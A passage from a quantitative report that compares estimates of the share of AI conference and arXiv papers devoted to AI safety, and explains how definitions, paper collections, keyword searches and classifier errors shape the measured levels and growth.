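Main-track counts also omit some peer-reviewed papers. Silva and Oduro excluded Findings papers, which the language-processing conferences publish outside the main programme, and tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where researchers may well send the safety tests they build. AAAI now has a separate alignment track, which the computer science bibliography DBLP lists under its own heading in *40th AAAI 2026* (2026). The second paper under that heading is about explainable AI, which Silva and Oduro would probably class as reliability. A future count would have to decide whether to include such a track, and whether to accept the conference's judgement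 of which papers belong in it.

### The jump between 2023 and 2024

Between 2023 and 2024, the safety share rose by 2.6 percentage points at the three conferences and by 2.5 points at the ten (derived from the counts above), compared with 0.8 and 1.0 points over the previous three years combined. There were 3.7 times as many safety papers in 2024 as in 2023 at the three conferences, and 3.6 times as many at the ten. The total number of accepted papers grew by a factor of 1.35 in both groups, so the safety share grew by a factor of 2.7 in each.

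With the jump, safety also began to account for more of the conferences' growth. From 2022 to 2023, the yearly total at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS grew by 1,621 papers and the safety total by 53, so safety accounted for 3 percent of the increase (derived: 53 ÷ 1,621). It accounted for 12 percent from 2023 to 2024 (derived: 269 ÷ 2,286) and 11 percent from 2024 to 2025 (derived: 374 ÷ 3,344). Safety's share of all papers at the three conferences kept rising by about 2 points a year after the jump.

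Authors submit papers several months before a conference. They submitted papers for the three 2024 conferences between September 2023 and May 2024, so much of the work behind the jump dates from 2023.

A keyword count also shows a jump in 2024. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), uses keywords to find papers on responsible AI at six conferences. Its security and safety category grew from 276 papers in 2023 to 521 in 2024, a factor of 1.9, after falling slightly the year before. Because the method is different, this is better evidence for the timing than the agreement between two similar language models. However, it suggests a smaller increase. The share grew by a factor of 1.4, because the total number of papers accepted at those conferences also grew, by a factor of 1.37 (derived from Silva and Oduro's totals for the same six).

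### Safety papers and ethics papers

In 2020 the ten conferences published 318 ethics papers and 34 safety papers, a ratio of about nine to one. In 2025 they published slightly more papers on safety (1,282, or 6.4 percent of all papers) than on ethics (1,213, or 6.0 percent). Over all six years they published nearly twice as many papers on ethics (4,226) as on safety (2,182).

Silva and Oduro describe the ethics share as staying between 5 and 7 percent. Their counts give 4.6 percent for the first year and 6.0 percent for the last (derived: 318 ÷ 6,946 and 1,213 ÷ 20,160), so the share grew by a factor of 1.3. Ethics research therefore grew somewhat faster than the collection as a whole, but safety research grew faster still and overtook it.

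The size of safety's lead over ethics depends on which conferences are in the collection. The three ethics conferences publish about a third of the ethics papers but only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers. Without them, safety leads by 1,255 papers to 836 in 2025, or 6.4 percent to 4.2 percent. With them, the lead is only 69 papers, and adding a few more ethics conferences could reverse it.

The comparison between safety and ethics also depends on the rule that each paper belongs to one class. A paper on social bias in a language model usually goes to ethics, unless its main concern is safety in frontier models. The ethics class contains 690 papers whose main topic is social bias or harmful depictions of groups. Moving all of them to safety would give 2,872 safety papers and 3,536 ethics papers over the six years (derived: 2,182 + 690 and 4,226 − 690). The totals would be much closer, and the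 year in which safety overtook ethics would stay at 2025 or move earlier, depending on when those 690 papers appeared.

Roytburg and Miller found a more even balance over the same years, using a broader definition of safety that includes robustness and explainability. They started with 102,329 papers, including workshop papers, demonstrations and tutorials that appear in the published proceedings. After filtering, they kept 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, which is 6.3 percent of the total (derived: 6,442 ÷ 102,329).

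They divided these papers into safety and ethics by counting how many keywords of each kind a paper matched. Of these papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both. Safety's share over the window is thus 2.8 percent without the mixed papers and 3.4 percent with them (derived: 2,874 ÷ 102,329 and 3,483 ÷ 102,329). The language model that checked the keyword matches also assigned each paper a category, but this division uses the keywords.

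The yearly counts cover safety and ethics together: 510 papers in 2020, 667 in 2021, 938 in 2022, 1,181 in 2023, 1,871 in 2024 and 1,275 in 2025. The count dropped in 2025 because that year's NeurIPS and ICML proceedings had not yet appeared in the databases that Roytburg and Miller used. They also downloaded their language-processing records in October 2025, before EMNLP met in November, so that conference's papers are probably missing too.

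NeurIPS and ICML accounted for 1,444 of the 5,167 papers from 2020 to 2024 (derived: 1,038 + 406). The other conferences averaged about 745 papers a year in that period (derived: 3,723 ÷ 5), well below their 1,275 in the incomplete data for 2025. The total across all the conferences rose by a factor of 3.7 from 2020 to 2024 (derived: 1,871 ÷ 510), the last year that can be used to measure growth.

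Roytburg and Miller do not report the total number of papers for each year, so their counts do not give an annual share. Silva and Oduro's ten conferences grew 2.1-fold between 2020 and 2024 (derived: 14,513 ÷ 6,946). If Roytburg and Miller's larger collection grew at the same rate, its combined share of safety and ethics papers rose about 1.8-fold (derived: 3.67 ÷ 2.09). This estimate is rough because more than half of the larger collection is language-processing work, much of it from outside the main conferences.

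The totals by conference are more informative:

| Collection, 2020–2025 | All papers | Safety or ethics papers | Share (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 15,407 | 1,038 | 6.7% |
| ICLR | 10,599 | 602 | 5.7% |
| AAAI | 14,137 | 779 | 5.5% |
| ICML | 7,979 | 406 | 5.1% |
| Language-processing conferences | 52,604 | 2,156 | 4.1% |
| FAccT | 890 | 814 | 91.5% |
| AIES | 583 | 535 | 91.8% |
| SaTML | 130 | 112 | 86.2% |

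FAccT, AIES and SaTML (a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning) together contribute 1.6 percent of the collection and 23 percent of the safety and ethics papers. Without them, the combined share falls from 6.3 to 4.9 percent (derived from 4,981 ÷ 100,726).

The differences between the large conferences are less reliable. Roytburg and Miller's keyword search matched 12.8 percent of NeurIPS papers and 5.8 percent of ICLR papers (derived from 1,970 ÷ 15,407 and 613 ÷ 10,599). The language model then rejected nearly half of the NeurIPS matches but only 11 of the 613 from ICLR. Researchers send similar work to both conferences, so the search probably worked differently on the two sets of records.

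### Keyword counts with a higher starting point

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) report the highest share in any of these counts and argue that safety research neglects addiction to chatbots and the loss of human skills. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the main language-processing conferences. The search matched about 600 papers in 2022 (9 percent) and over 2,000 in 2025 (12 percent).

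The 12 percent is a share of all papers at those conferences, not just those on generative AI, the study's subject. Chalkidis and Søgaard put the number of generative AI papers in 2025 at about 9,000, roughly half of the total, which implies about 18,000 papers overall. Twelve percent of that is 2,160, which fits "over 2,000", whereas 2,000 out of 9,000 would be 22 percent (derived). The figure's denominator is therefore comparable with that of the counts by language models.

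It counts a far broader range of papers as safety research. The search uses general safety keywords, including "safe", "harm", "threat" and "risk", as well as terms for every subtopic, including fairness, hate speech, misinformation and mental health. Factual accuracy and discrimination are the two largest areas. A paper on reducing factual errors would count as safety here but would fall under truthfulness or reliability in the Tracker.

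Some of the listed words also have ordinary technical meanings. "Risk" can mean a model's expected error, and "representation", listed under fairness, usually refers to how a model encodes its data. After looking through the results, Chalkidis and Søgaard replaced some general terms with narrower ones, such as "child" with "child abuse". They did not check the matches by hand, and they say they were interested in the general trend, not precise numbers.

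They report that safety papers made up about 15 percent of papers at FAccT, a conference whose full name includes "fairness". A search for "fairness" alone would presumably match more than that, so the search they ran was probably narrower than the printed list.

By this count, the share grew by a factor of 1.3 between 2022 and 2025 (derived: 12 ÷ 9). Over the same years, the Tracker's share grew by a factor of 6.3 (derived: 6.07 ÷ 0.96). The two increases are closer in percentage points, at 3 by this count and 5.1 by the Tracker's.

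Stanford HAI's count of responsible-AI papers is broader still in subject, covering privacy, fairness and transparency as well as security and safety. It includes papers from AAAI, AIES, FAccT, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS. The count rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025, a factor of 4.6 (derived), and grew 19 percent in the last year.

In 2025, responsible-AI papers made up between 7.6 and 8 percent of accepted papers at each of the four general conferences. Stanford HAI describes this share as flat since 2019. The number of responsible-AI papers had grown at about the same rate as the total number of accepted papers.

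Stanford HAI does not publish an annual share for security and safety on its own. Silva and Oduro's totals for the same six conferences can serve as the denominator from 2020 on. As a check, applying Stanford HAI's percentages for 2025 to those totals gives 1,483 responsible-AI papers, within 3 percent of the published 1,521. All the shares in this table are derived:

| Year | Accepted papers at the six conferences | Responsible-AI papers | Security and safety papers |
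|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,417 | 489 (9.0%) | 168 (3.1%) |
| 2021 | 6,253 | 644 (10.3%) | 215 (3.4%) |
| 2022 | 6,646 | 696 (10.5%) | 285 (4.3%) |
| 2023 | 8,580 | 992 (11.6%) | 276 (3.2%) |
| 2024 | 11,738 | 1,278 (10.9%) | 521 (4.4%) |
| 2025 | 15,945 | 1,521 (9.5%) | 641 (4.0%) |

The overall shares are higher than 8 percent because the total includes FAccT and AIES, where most papers are about responsible AI. Security and safety grew by about 30 percent relative to the rest of AI between 2020 and 2025 (derived: 4.02 ÷ 3.10 = 1.30). It is the fastest-growing part of responsible AI in absolute numbers, but its share was lower in 2025 than in 2022.

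AAAI makes the comparison between 2024 and 2025 less reliable. Its responsible-AI share fell from around 13 percent to 8 percent, which implies a drop from about 330 papers to 255 even as the conference grew (derived: 0.13 × 2,517 and 0.08 × 3,182). Without AAAI, the share at the other five conferences was 10.3 percent in 2024 and 9.9 percent in 2025, so it would still be nearly flat.

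## Have safety papers gained on the growth of AI papers on arXiv?

The number of safety papers on arXiv grew about ninefold between 2022 and 2025, while none of the three main AI categories grew much more than threefold. Safety's share therefore rose by a factor of about 2.8 relative to cs.AI and 5.5 relative to cs.LG. These figures are rougher than the conference ones because nobody has a complete list of the safety papers on arXiv or an exact count of the AI papers.

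### Why arXiv is harder to count than a conference

arXiv has neither a conference's tidy list of papers nor a category for safety. Most safety papers are probably in cs.AI, cs.LG or cs.CL, but some are elsewhere. Work on attacking models often goes to cs.CR (cryptography and security), and governance papers go to cs.CY (computers and society).

Adding up the AI categories can inflate the denominator considerably, because some papers are listed in more than one. In *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, the physicist Contaldi (2026) counted 6,008 papers in cs.AI, 5,730 in cs.LG and 2,880 in cs.CL for September 2026. These add up to 14,618, about three-quarters of the 19,618 papers in all of computer science that month. The real number of AI papers is lower, but Contaldi does not report how many papers the categories share.

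Keyword searches can inflate the count of safety papers in the same way. If a researcher searches separately for interpretability and red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) and adds the results, a paper on both topics counts twice.

### A keyword count without repeats

The 2026 post that counted papers on RLHF, a history of AI safety published on the forum LessWrong, also gives yearly totals that avoid this problem. Its author first searched titles and abstracts separately for synonyms of each of 23 research directions. The results overlapped heavily. The alignment search returned nearly everything, and the results for constitutional AI (training a model to follow a written set of principles) were a subset of those for RLHF.

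The author then combined phrases specific to safety into a single query, so that a paper containing several of them comes up only once. The counts go by submission date:

| Year | Safety papers | Growth factor from the year before (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | |
| 2022 | 427 | 1.2 |
| 2023 | 890 | 2.1 |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 2.5 |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 1.7 |

The fastest growth was from 2023 to 2024, the same year as the jump at the conferences.

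The author calls these counts a proxy and describes several keyword problems in the separate searches. The bare word "interpretability" matched almost all general machine learning papers, and dropping it cut that count severalfold. The search for truthfulness mostly found ordinary language-processing papers on factual errors, so the author left it out of the field's total.

Interpretability papers, counted with the stricter wording, rose from 81 in 2022 to 657 in 2025, a factor of 8.1. Safety papers as a whole grew by a similar factor of 8.9, from 427 to 3,813, which makes it less likely that the overall growth comes from one unreliable keyword.

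New terms also make growth hard to measure, because a phrase often becomes common on arXiv years after the work it describes began. The phrase "agent foundations", meaning the mathematical study of idealised agents, rarely appears there before 2024, although researchers were working on the subject by 2013. A search for today's terms probably misses a larger share of early safety papers than of recent ones, which would exaggerate the growth.

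### A collection built from citations

Another LessWrong author, a former quantitative trader, used citations to build a database of safety papers published since 2020. The author asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to find as many safety papers and existing lists of them as it could, which produced about 350 papers. The author then gathered the roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of those. Claude confidently classified about 3,000 of them as safety papers, and read, summarised and tagged each one. The database has since grown to nearly 4,000 papers.

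Finding papers through citations avoids the problem of changing vocabulary but biases the database towards the starting papers, as the author acknowledges. The database also under-represents work that is not on arXiv, and the author expects gaps in 2020 and 2021 in particular.

The citation rule would also distort a trend, so the database is better for finding papers than for measuring growth. A paper from 2020 can cite only the papers among the 350 that existed by then, while a paper from 2025 can cite nearly all of them. Recent papers therefore reach the threshold of three more easily, and the yearly count would tend to rise even if the amount of safety research stayed the same.

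The keyword query matched 7,672 papers from 2021 to 2025 (summed from the table), about twice as many as the whole database, which gives some idea of how uncertain the numerator is. The query probably matches many papers that Claude would reject, and the citation rule probably misses many real safety papers. A paper on safe control of robots, for example, may cite none of the 350.

Using a language model to classify every AI paper on arXiv would avoid the citation bias and rely less on keywords. The AI Safety Research Tracker's website has an experimental arXiv trend line, but the tracker's write-up, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, gives no figures from that line and leaves arXiv preprints to future work. The keyword series is therefore the only yearly arXiv count to compare with the growth of AI papers.

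### Growth against the AI categories

Contaldi fitted a constant yearly growth rate to each category's monthly counts from January 2022 to November 2025, after adjusting for the season and the number of weekdays in each month. Cubing the yearly factor gives the growth over the three years from 2022 to 2025. The last two columns are derived:

| Papers compared with | Fitted growth per year | Growth factor, 2022–2025 | Growth factor of safety's share |
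|---|---|---|---|
| cs.AI | 46.6% | 1.466³ = 3.15 | 8.93 ÷ 3.15 = 2.8 |
| cs.CL | 44.1% | 1.441³ = 2.99 | 8.93 ÷ 2.99 = 3.0 |
| cs.LG | 17.7% | 1.177³ = 1.63 | 8.93 ÷ 1.63 = 5.5 |
| All computer science | 24.2% | 1.242³ = 1.92 | 8.93 ÷ 1.92 = 4.7 |

The calculation assumes that each category's yearly total grew at the fitted rate. We can check this for cs.AI against arXiv's monthly lists. *Authors and titles for cs.AI in Oct 2022* has 1,707 entries, and *Authors and titles for October 2025* (2025) has 4,912, or 2.88 times as many. Using 2.88 instead of 3.15 gives a growth factor of 3.1 for the share (derived: 8.93 ÷ 2.88).

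Steady growth is a less accurate assumption for cs.CL because its growth slowed. Contaldi's best candidate for a change in the growth rate is February 2024, and the category grew by 21 percent in the first nine months of 2025. Safety papers grew by 74 percent in 2025, so they gained more on cs.CL that year than the fitted rate would suggest. The ratio of safety papers to cs.CL papers rose by a factor of about 1.4, and the ratio to cs.AI papers rose by about 1.2 (derived as 1.74 ÷ 1.21 and 1.74 ÷ 1.405, using January to September growth for the categories).

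cs.AI grew much faster than cs.LG, which is odd because the two cover much of the same research. One possible reason is that authors increasingly cross-list papers on language models to cs.AI, and Contaldi's counts include cross-lists. If so, part of the category's growth comes from a change in labelling, and the factor of 2.8 understates safety's gain.

The calculation also assumes that the keyword query worked equally well in 2022 and 2025. Only large errors would erase the gain against cs.AI. The gain would disappear if all 427 matches in 2022 were real safety papers but only about 1,350 of the 3,813 matches in 2025 were (derived: 427 × 3.15). It would also disappear if the query missed nearly two-thirds of the safety papers in 2022 and none in 2025.

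Errors half that size are easier to imagine, since Roytburg and Miller's language model rejected nearly half of their keyword matches. If half of the 2025 matches were false and none of the 2022 matches were, the share would still have risen 1.4-fold against cs.AI and 2.3-fold against all of computer science (derived: 2.8 ÷ 2 and 4.7 ÷ 2). Some of the 2022 matches were surely false too, which would make the rise larger.

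### Safety papers as a percentage of AI papers

arXiv publishes yearly totals for computer science as a whole, so the fitted rates are not needed here. *Article statistics for 2022* lists 70,084 articles and 11,907 cross-lists, a total of 81,991. *Article statistics for 2025* gives a total of 152,218. Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of computer science papers in 2022 to 2.5 percent in 2025 (derived: 427 ÷ 81,991 and 3,813 ÷ 152,218). The share grew by a factor of 4.8, almost the same as with the fitted rate.

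Computer science also includes databases, networking and other fields, so safety's share of AI papers must be higher than this. Yearly totals for the AI categories can be estimated from Contaldi's figures. The cs.AI category had 6,008 papers in September 2026, 42.7% more than a year earlier, which gives about 4,210 for September 2025 (derived: 6,008 ÷ 1.427). In computer science as a whole, the 2025 total was 10.67 times the September count (derived: 152,218 ÷ 14,261). If cs.AI followed the same pattern, it had about 45,000 papers in 2025.

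The same method gives the 2025 totals for cs.LG and cs.CL, and dividing by the three-year growth factors gives those for 2022. Everything in this table is derived except the totals for computer science, which are sums of arXiv's published figures:

| Papers compared with | Total, 2022 | Total, 2025 | Safety papers as a percentage, 2022 | Safety papers as a percentage, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
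| cs.AI | 14,000 | 45,000 | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| cs.CL | 8,600 | 26,000 | 5.0% | 15% |
| cs.LG | 30,000 | 49,000 | 1.4% | 7.8% |
| Sum of the three, with repeats | 53,000 | 120,000 | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| All computer science | 81,991 | 152,218 | 0.5% | 2.5% |

The category totals could be off by about 10 percent. Scaling up the October 2025 list in the same way gives 49,000 cs.AI papers instead of 45,000 (derived: 4,912 × 152,218 ÷ 15,239).

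The keyword query also matches papers outside each category, so the percentages for single categories are not true shares. For example, the 15 percent for cs.CL is not the proportion of its papers that are about safety. The table does give a range for the three categories combined. Together they contain at least as many different papers as cs.LG, the largest, and at most the sum of the three totals, which counts some papers more than once. Safety's share of AI papers on arXiv was therefore between 0.8 and 1.4 percent in 2022, and between 3.2 and 7.8 percent in 2025.

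Even if the overlap between categories changed in the least favourable way, the share more than doubled, from 1.4 to 3.2 percent. The upper and lower limits are both a little too high because some of the safety papers belong to none of the three categories. The Tracker's shares for the three conferences, 1.0 percent in 2022 and 6.1 percent in 2025, each fall within the range for that year.

### Growth of the AI categories in 2026

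The number of AI papers has kept growing. Contaldi found that from January to September 2026, cs.AI grew 42.7 percent over the same months of 2025, cs.LG 25.3 percent, cs.CL 19.2 percent and computer science as a whole 33.0 percent. By about 10 May, *Authors and titles for 2026* listed 19,667 entries for cs.AI, more than the estimated total for all of 2022.

Safety would need about 5,100 papers in 2026 (3,813 × 1.33) to keep its share of computer science papers, and about 5,400 (3,813 × 1.427) to keep up with cs.AI. Either would be slower growth than in any year since 2022. The LessWrong keyword series covers only the first half of 2026, so the annual share can't be calculated from it yet.

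arXiv as a whole grew unusually fast in 2026, and September's 40,363 submissions were a record. Contaldi attributes this mainly to AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks such as analysing data and drafting a paper with little supervision. The surge began between December 2025 and February 2026, shortly after companies released a group of models built for such work.

Contaldi extended each field's earlier trend and compared it with actual submissions from December 2025 to September 2026. Mathematics papers without a computer science label were 27 percent above trend, and in September there were twice as many as a year before. The AI categories did not see a similar rise. Papers in cs.AI were 5 percent below trend and those in cs.CL were 21 percent below, with no break in either trend in 2026. Papers in cs.LG were 5.5 percent above trend, with weak signs of a break.

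The lists show fast but not accelerating growth in cs.AI. Entries rose from 1,146 in *Authors and titles for July 2022* (2022) to 4,580 in *Authors and titles for July 2026*, a factor of 4.0, or 41 percent a year (derived).

### What machine-written papers could do to the share

The cs.AI category could contain many machine-written papers even though its growth trend shows no break. Researchers took up chatbots during the 2022 to 2025 trend, so machine assistance could explain some of the growth in those years. Contaldi's comparison with other fields suggests that it explains only a small part. Papers without a computer science label grew by 8.1 percent a year up to November 2025, in line with arXiv's long-run rate, although researchers in those fields had chatbots too.

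Contaldi's paper is itself an example of newer, AI-assisted research. Claude Opus 5.5 retrieved the data, ran the analysis and wrote a complete draft under Contaldi's direction in about 3.75 hours. Contaldi estimates that the work would otherwise have taken at least a week.

Machine-written papers change the safety share only if safety is more or less common among them than among other papers. Suppose 10,000 more computer science papers, all machine-written, had appeared in 2025. If about 250 of them had been safety papers, the share would have stayed at 2.5 percent. With none, it would have fallen to 2.4 percent (derived: 3,813 ÷ 162,218), and with 1,000 it would have risen to 3.0 percent (derived: 4,813 ÷ 162,218). Because there are so few safety papers, a modest number of machine-written ones can change the share more than a much larger number of papers on other topics.

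It is unknown whether safety attracts more of these papers than the rest of AI does. Contaldi found the largest increases in fields where researchers can do all their work at a desk, through formal reasoning and writing. Some safety research, such as theory or arguments about policy, fits that description, but some requires training and probing large models, which takes computing power.

Machine-written text could also raise the keyword count without adding any papers. Contaldi cites estimates that such text spread fastest in computer science abstracts. If language models tend to add phrases about safe or trustworthy AI when they polish an abstract, the query will match more papers that have little to do with safety.

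Survey papers, which summarise other research, have been an early concern. In *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) found 10,063 computer science papers from 2020 to 2024 with words such as "survey" or "review" in the title. Scores from a program that detects machine-written text rose after 2022, as did the number of authors who posted more than three surveys in a month with fewer than two collaborators. Such detectors make mistakes, but surveys could have only a limited effect on the denominator because they averaged about 2,000 a year, equal to 2.5 percent of computer science papers in 2022, the middle year (derived: 10,063 ÷ 5 ÷ 81,991).

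arXiv's response to these papers may matter more for the safety count. Its computer science section now takes review and position papers only after peer review, according to The Decoder, though ordinary research papers on the social effects of technology are unaffected. Safety researchers often write position papers proposing a policy or a research agenda, so the rule could remove proportionally more from the numerator than from the denominator. In July 2026, CERN Courier (2026) reported that authors also risk a year's suspension if they submit unchecked output from a language model, such as references to papers that do not exist.

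Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two new submissions per calendar month, including rejected papers. In its announcement, arXiv blamed part of the surge on a small number of people submitting very large numbers of papers. In mathematics, however, two-thirds of the growth came from an increase in the number of authors, according to Contaldi's data. Only 23.5 percent of the mathematics papers in September 2026 had an author with three or more papers that month, so the limit could have blocked at most that share.

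Early figures show no drop in submissions. By 23 October, arXiv had received 31,672 for the month, 14 percent more than in all of October 2025. Nobody has published equivalent figures for AI papers, but the limit probably has even less effect on them. It applies to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns submitting. AI papers usually have several authors, whereas 37 percent of the September papers in mathematics had only one.

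## Why do the estimates disagree about the level and the rise?

The estimates disagree mainly because researchers define safety differently. Two teams labelled some of the same papers, so we can see how much the definition matters. Silva and Oduro searched their collection for the papers that Roytburg and Miller kept, matching titles within each conference and year. They found 4,317 of 5,446, or 79 percent. Many of the missing ones are probably workshop papers or demonstrations, which Silva and Oduro did not collect.

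### The same papers under two definitions

The rows of this table are Roytburg and Miller's labels. The percentages show where the same papers went in Silva and Oduro's first pass:

| Earlier label | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

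The studies agree on about four in five ethics papers, but on only about one in four safety papers. Roytburg and Miller treat explainability as part of safety, which gives them 2,226 safety papers (derived: 1,882 + 344). Silva and Oduro's rules give about 678 (derived: 0.047 × 2,091 + 0.273 × 1,882 + 0.192 × 344). The broader definition therefore yields 3.3 times as many safety papers from the same set. If the second pass removed its usual 31 percent from the 678, the ratio would be nearly 5.

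Nearly a third of the earlier study's safety papers were about reliability, which covers robustness, estimating a model's uncertainty, and verification (proving that a system stays within set limits). An example is a method that stops an image classifier from misreading a road sign with a sticker on it. There is a good case for calling this safety. Roytburg and Miller drew their keywords from surveys of the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early research agenda, and one of its five problems is robustness when conditions differ from those in training. Silva and Oduro keep such papers separate so that general gains in reliability don't count as safety. Companies would probably pay for much of this work even if they had no interest in safety, because a more reliable model is a better product.

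Another third went to general machine learning. Silva and Oduro explain that these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense. Their example is conservative reinforcement learning, in which a system that learns by trial and error avoids actions it knows little about. Researchers often want this caution because it gives better results from limited data. But safe exploration, or learning without causing damage, is also one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so a paper on a cautious robot could reasonably be classed as either safety or general machine learning.

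Explainability papers fell into all four classes. Silva and Oduro divide them by purpose. They count work that gives general insight into how models reason as safety, explanations meant for the people a decision affects as ethics, and methods for explaining a particular model's outputs after it produces them as reliability. A method that shows which part of a scan led a hospital's model to suspect a tumour would probably count as reliability, but it could also count as safety, since a doctor who sees the reason may catch a mistake.

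Silva and Oduro deliberately chose a narrow definition. They took it from the frameworks in which leading AI companies list the dangers that would trigger extra safeguards, because these frameworks determine which risks the companies act on. They acknowledge that it is narrower than the definition in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which also covers malfunctions and risks to society as a whole. The company frameworks also differ from one another. NVIDIA's covers unlawful discrimination at scale and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes, both of which would usually count as ethics under Silva and Oduro's rules.

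They suggest that readers who prefer a broader definition of safety add the reliability class to it. Together, the two classes would include 58 percent of the earlier study's safety papers (derived: 27.3 + 31.0). Most of the rest would still be classed as general machine learning.

### Safety papers that the broader study left out

Roytburg and Miller's broader study also lacks many papers that Silva and Oduro classified as safety. Only about 678 of the 3,172 safety papers from Silva and Oduro's first pass are among the matched papers. This is partly because Roytburg and Miller did not have the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, and probably not those of EMNLP. These three proceedings contain 10,423 of the papers in Silva and Oduro's study.

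We estimate that the missing proceedings contain about 810 safety papers (derived: 0.078 × 10,423). The 7.8 percent is the final share for 2025 plus 1.4 points. We added those points because, over all years, the first pass kept 990 more safety papers than the second, or 1.4 percent of the collection. That leaves roughly 2,360 safety papers in proceedings that both teams had. If the unmatched papers resemble the matched ones, Roytburg and Miller kept about 855 of those 2,360 (derived: 678 ÷ 0.793), a little over a third.

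The keyword search is the most likely cause of the disagreement. Several entries on its list of 114 safety terms are phrases such as "AI alignment research", which few abstracts contain. The search's measured recall of about 91 percent is probably too high, because the test papers came from the same surveys as the keywords and were more likely than other safety papers to contain those keywords.

Most of the roughly 1,500 missing papers would presumably meet the broad definition, since it includes alignment and interpretability. Adding them all would raise the broader study's share for the window by about 1.5 percentage points, from 2.8–3.4 percent to 4.3–4.9 percent (derived: 1,505 ÷ 102,329 = 1.5 percent). A broad definition can give a low count if the search misses many of the papers that meet it.

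### How the definition changes the rise

Silva and Oduro's counts show the effect of the definition while the papers, the years and the classifier stay the same. All the shares here are derived from their counts, and the middle row assumes that the first pass kept 1.4 percentage points more than the second in every year:

| What counts | 2020 | 2025 | Growth factor | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
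| Safety as a main goal | 0.5% | 6.4% | 13.0 | 5.9 |
| Safety as a main goal or a side note | 1.9% | 7.8% | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| Safety or ethics as a main goal | 5.1% | 12.4% | 2.4 | 7.3 |

Broad definitions give smaller growth factors because they include topics that were already large at the start. Suppose these older topics stay at 6 percent of all papers while narrow safety work rises from 0.5 to 6.4 percent. The broad share then rises from 6.5 to 12.4 percent. Both shares rise by 5.9 percentage points, but the narrow share grows by a factor of 12.8 and the broad share by a factor of 1.9.

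Counts from different studies follow the same pattern over matching years. All the growth factors below are derived:

| Count | Definition | 2020–2025 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro, ten conferences | Narrow | 13.0 | |
| Language-model count at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Narrow | 8.6 | 6.3 |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard, keywords | Broad | | 1.3 |
| Stanford HAI, security and safety | Keyword category | 1.3 | 0.94 |
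| Stanford HAI, all responsible AI | Broader still | 1.06 | 0.91 |

Large older topics can't explain all of the disagreement, because the shares would then have risen by about the same number of percentage points. From 2022 to 2025, the narrow share at the three conferences rose by 5.1 points, while Stanford HAI's security and safety share fell by 0.3 points. HAI's keyword category also had fewer papers in 2025, with 641 from six conferences, compared with 744 in the narrow count from only three of them.

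Interpretability probably accounts for some of the gap. It made up about a third of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count for 2025, whereas Stanford HAI treats explainability and transparency as separate from safety. Removing a third of the narrow count leaves about 500 papers (derived as 744 × 0.675). The keyword search may also have missed newer terms, which would understate the rise.

### How much the collection matters

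ETO's broad share also rose slowly, growing by a factor of about 1.3 from 2019 to 2024 for American and Chinese AI articles combined. The narrow share at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS grew by a factor of 12.5 over the same years (calculated as 4.155 ÷ 0.333). But these figures come from very different collections, so the definition can't be the only reason for the gap.

The 2024 levels show that the collection of papers matters too. The narrow share at the three conferences was 4.2 percent, while ETO's broad share for the two countries was about 2.9 percent by the smooth-growth estimate. ETO's definition includes nearly everything in the narrow one, so its share would have been higher if both studies had classified the same papers accurately. Safety papers are therefore probably more common at these conferences than in AI publishing as a whole, although ETO's classifier may also miss recent work.

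ETO's collection includes many articles that apply AI in other fields, such as medicine, but the medical articles alone are too few to explain the difference. Removing all of the nearly 200,000 articles on medicine from the denominator would raise the safety share only from about 3.0 to 3.4 percent, even if none of them were about safety (calculated as 56,000 ÷ 1,850,000 and 56,000 ÷ 1,650,000).

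Differences between countries are larger. ETO's share for 2019 to 2024 is 4.5 percent for the United States and 1.5 percent for China, using the same definition and classifier. Two collections could easily differ by a factor of two just because their authors come from a different mix of countries.

### What classifier errors do to a share

Classifier errors would affect the estimates even if everyone used the same definition and collection. Their effect depends on recall, the false-positive rate and the true share:

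measured share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

The first part is the safety papers that the classifier finds, and the second is the other papers that it wrongly adds. The table below uses a recall of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent:

| True share | Safety papers found | Other papers wrongly added | Measured share | False hits among all hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
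| 1% | 0.80% | 0.99% | 1.8% | 55% |
| 2% | 1.60% | 0.98% | 2.6% | 38% |
| 4% | 3.20% | 0.96% | 4.2% | 23% |

If 2 percent of AI papers are really about safety, over a third of the papers that the classifier labels as safety are about something else. The measured share is only 0.6 percentage points too high because the classifier also misses a fifth of the real safety papers.

The growth factor is less accurate. When the true share rises from 1 to 4 percent, the measured share rises from 1.8 to 4.2 percent, so a fourfold rise looks like a 2.3-fold one (derived: 4.16 ÷ 1.79). False positives add almost 1 percentage point to both the starting and final shares, which is a large addition to the low starting share. The measured rise in percentage points is closer to the true one, at 2.4 instead of 3.

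If a classifier's recall and false-positive rate stay constant, its errors can hide part of a rise in the share of safety papers but can't create one. A false rise would require the classifier to identify a larger fraction of the safety papers over time or to mislabel a larger fraction of the other papers as safety papers.

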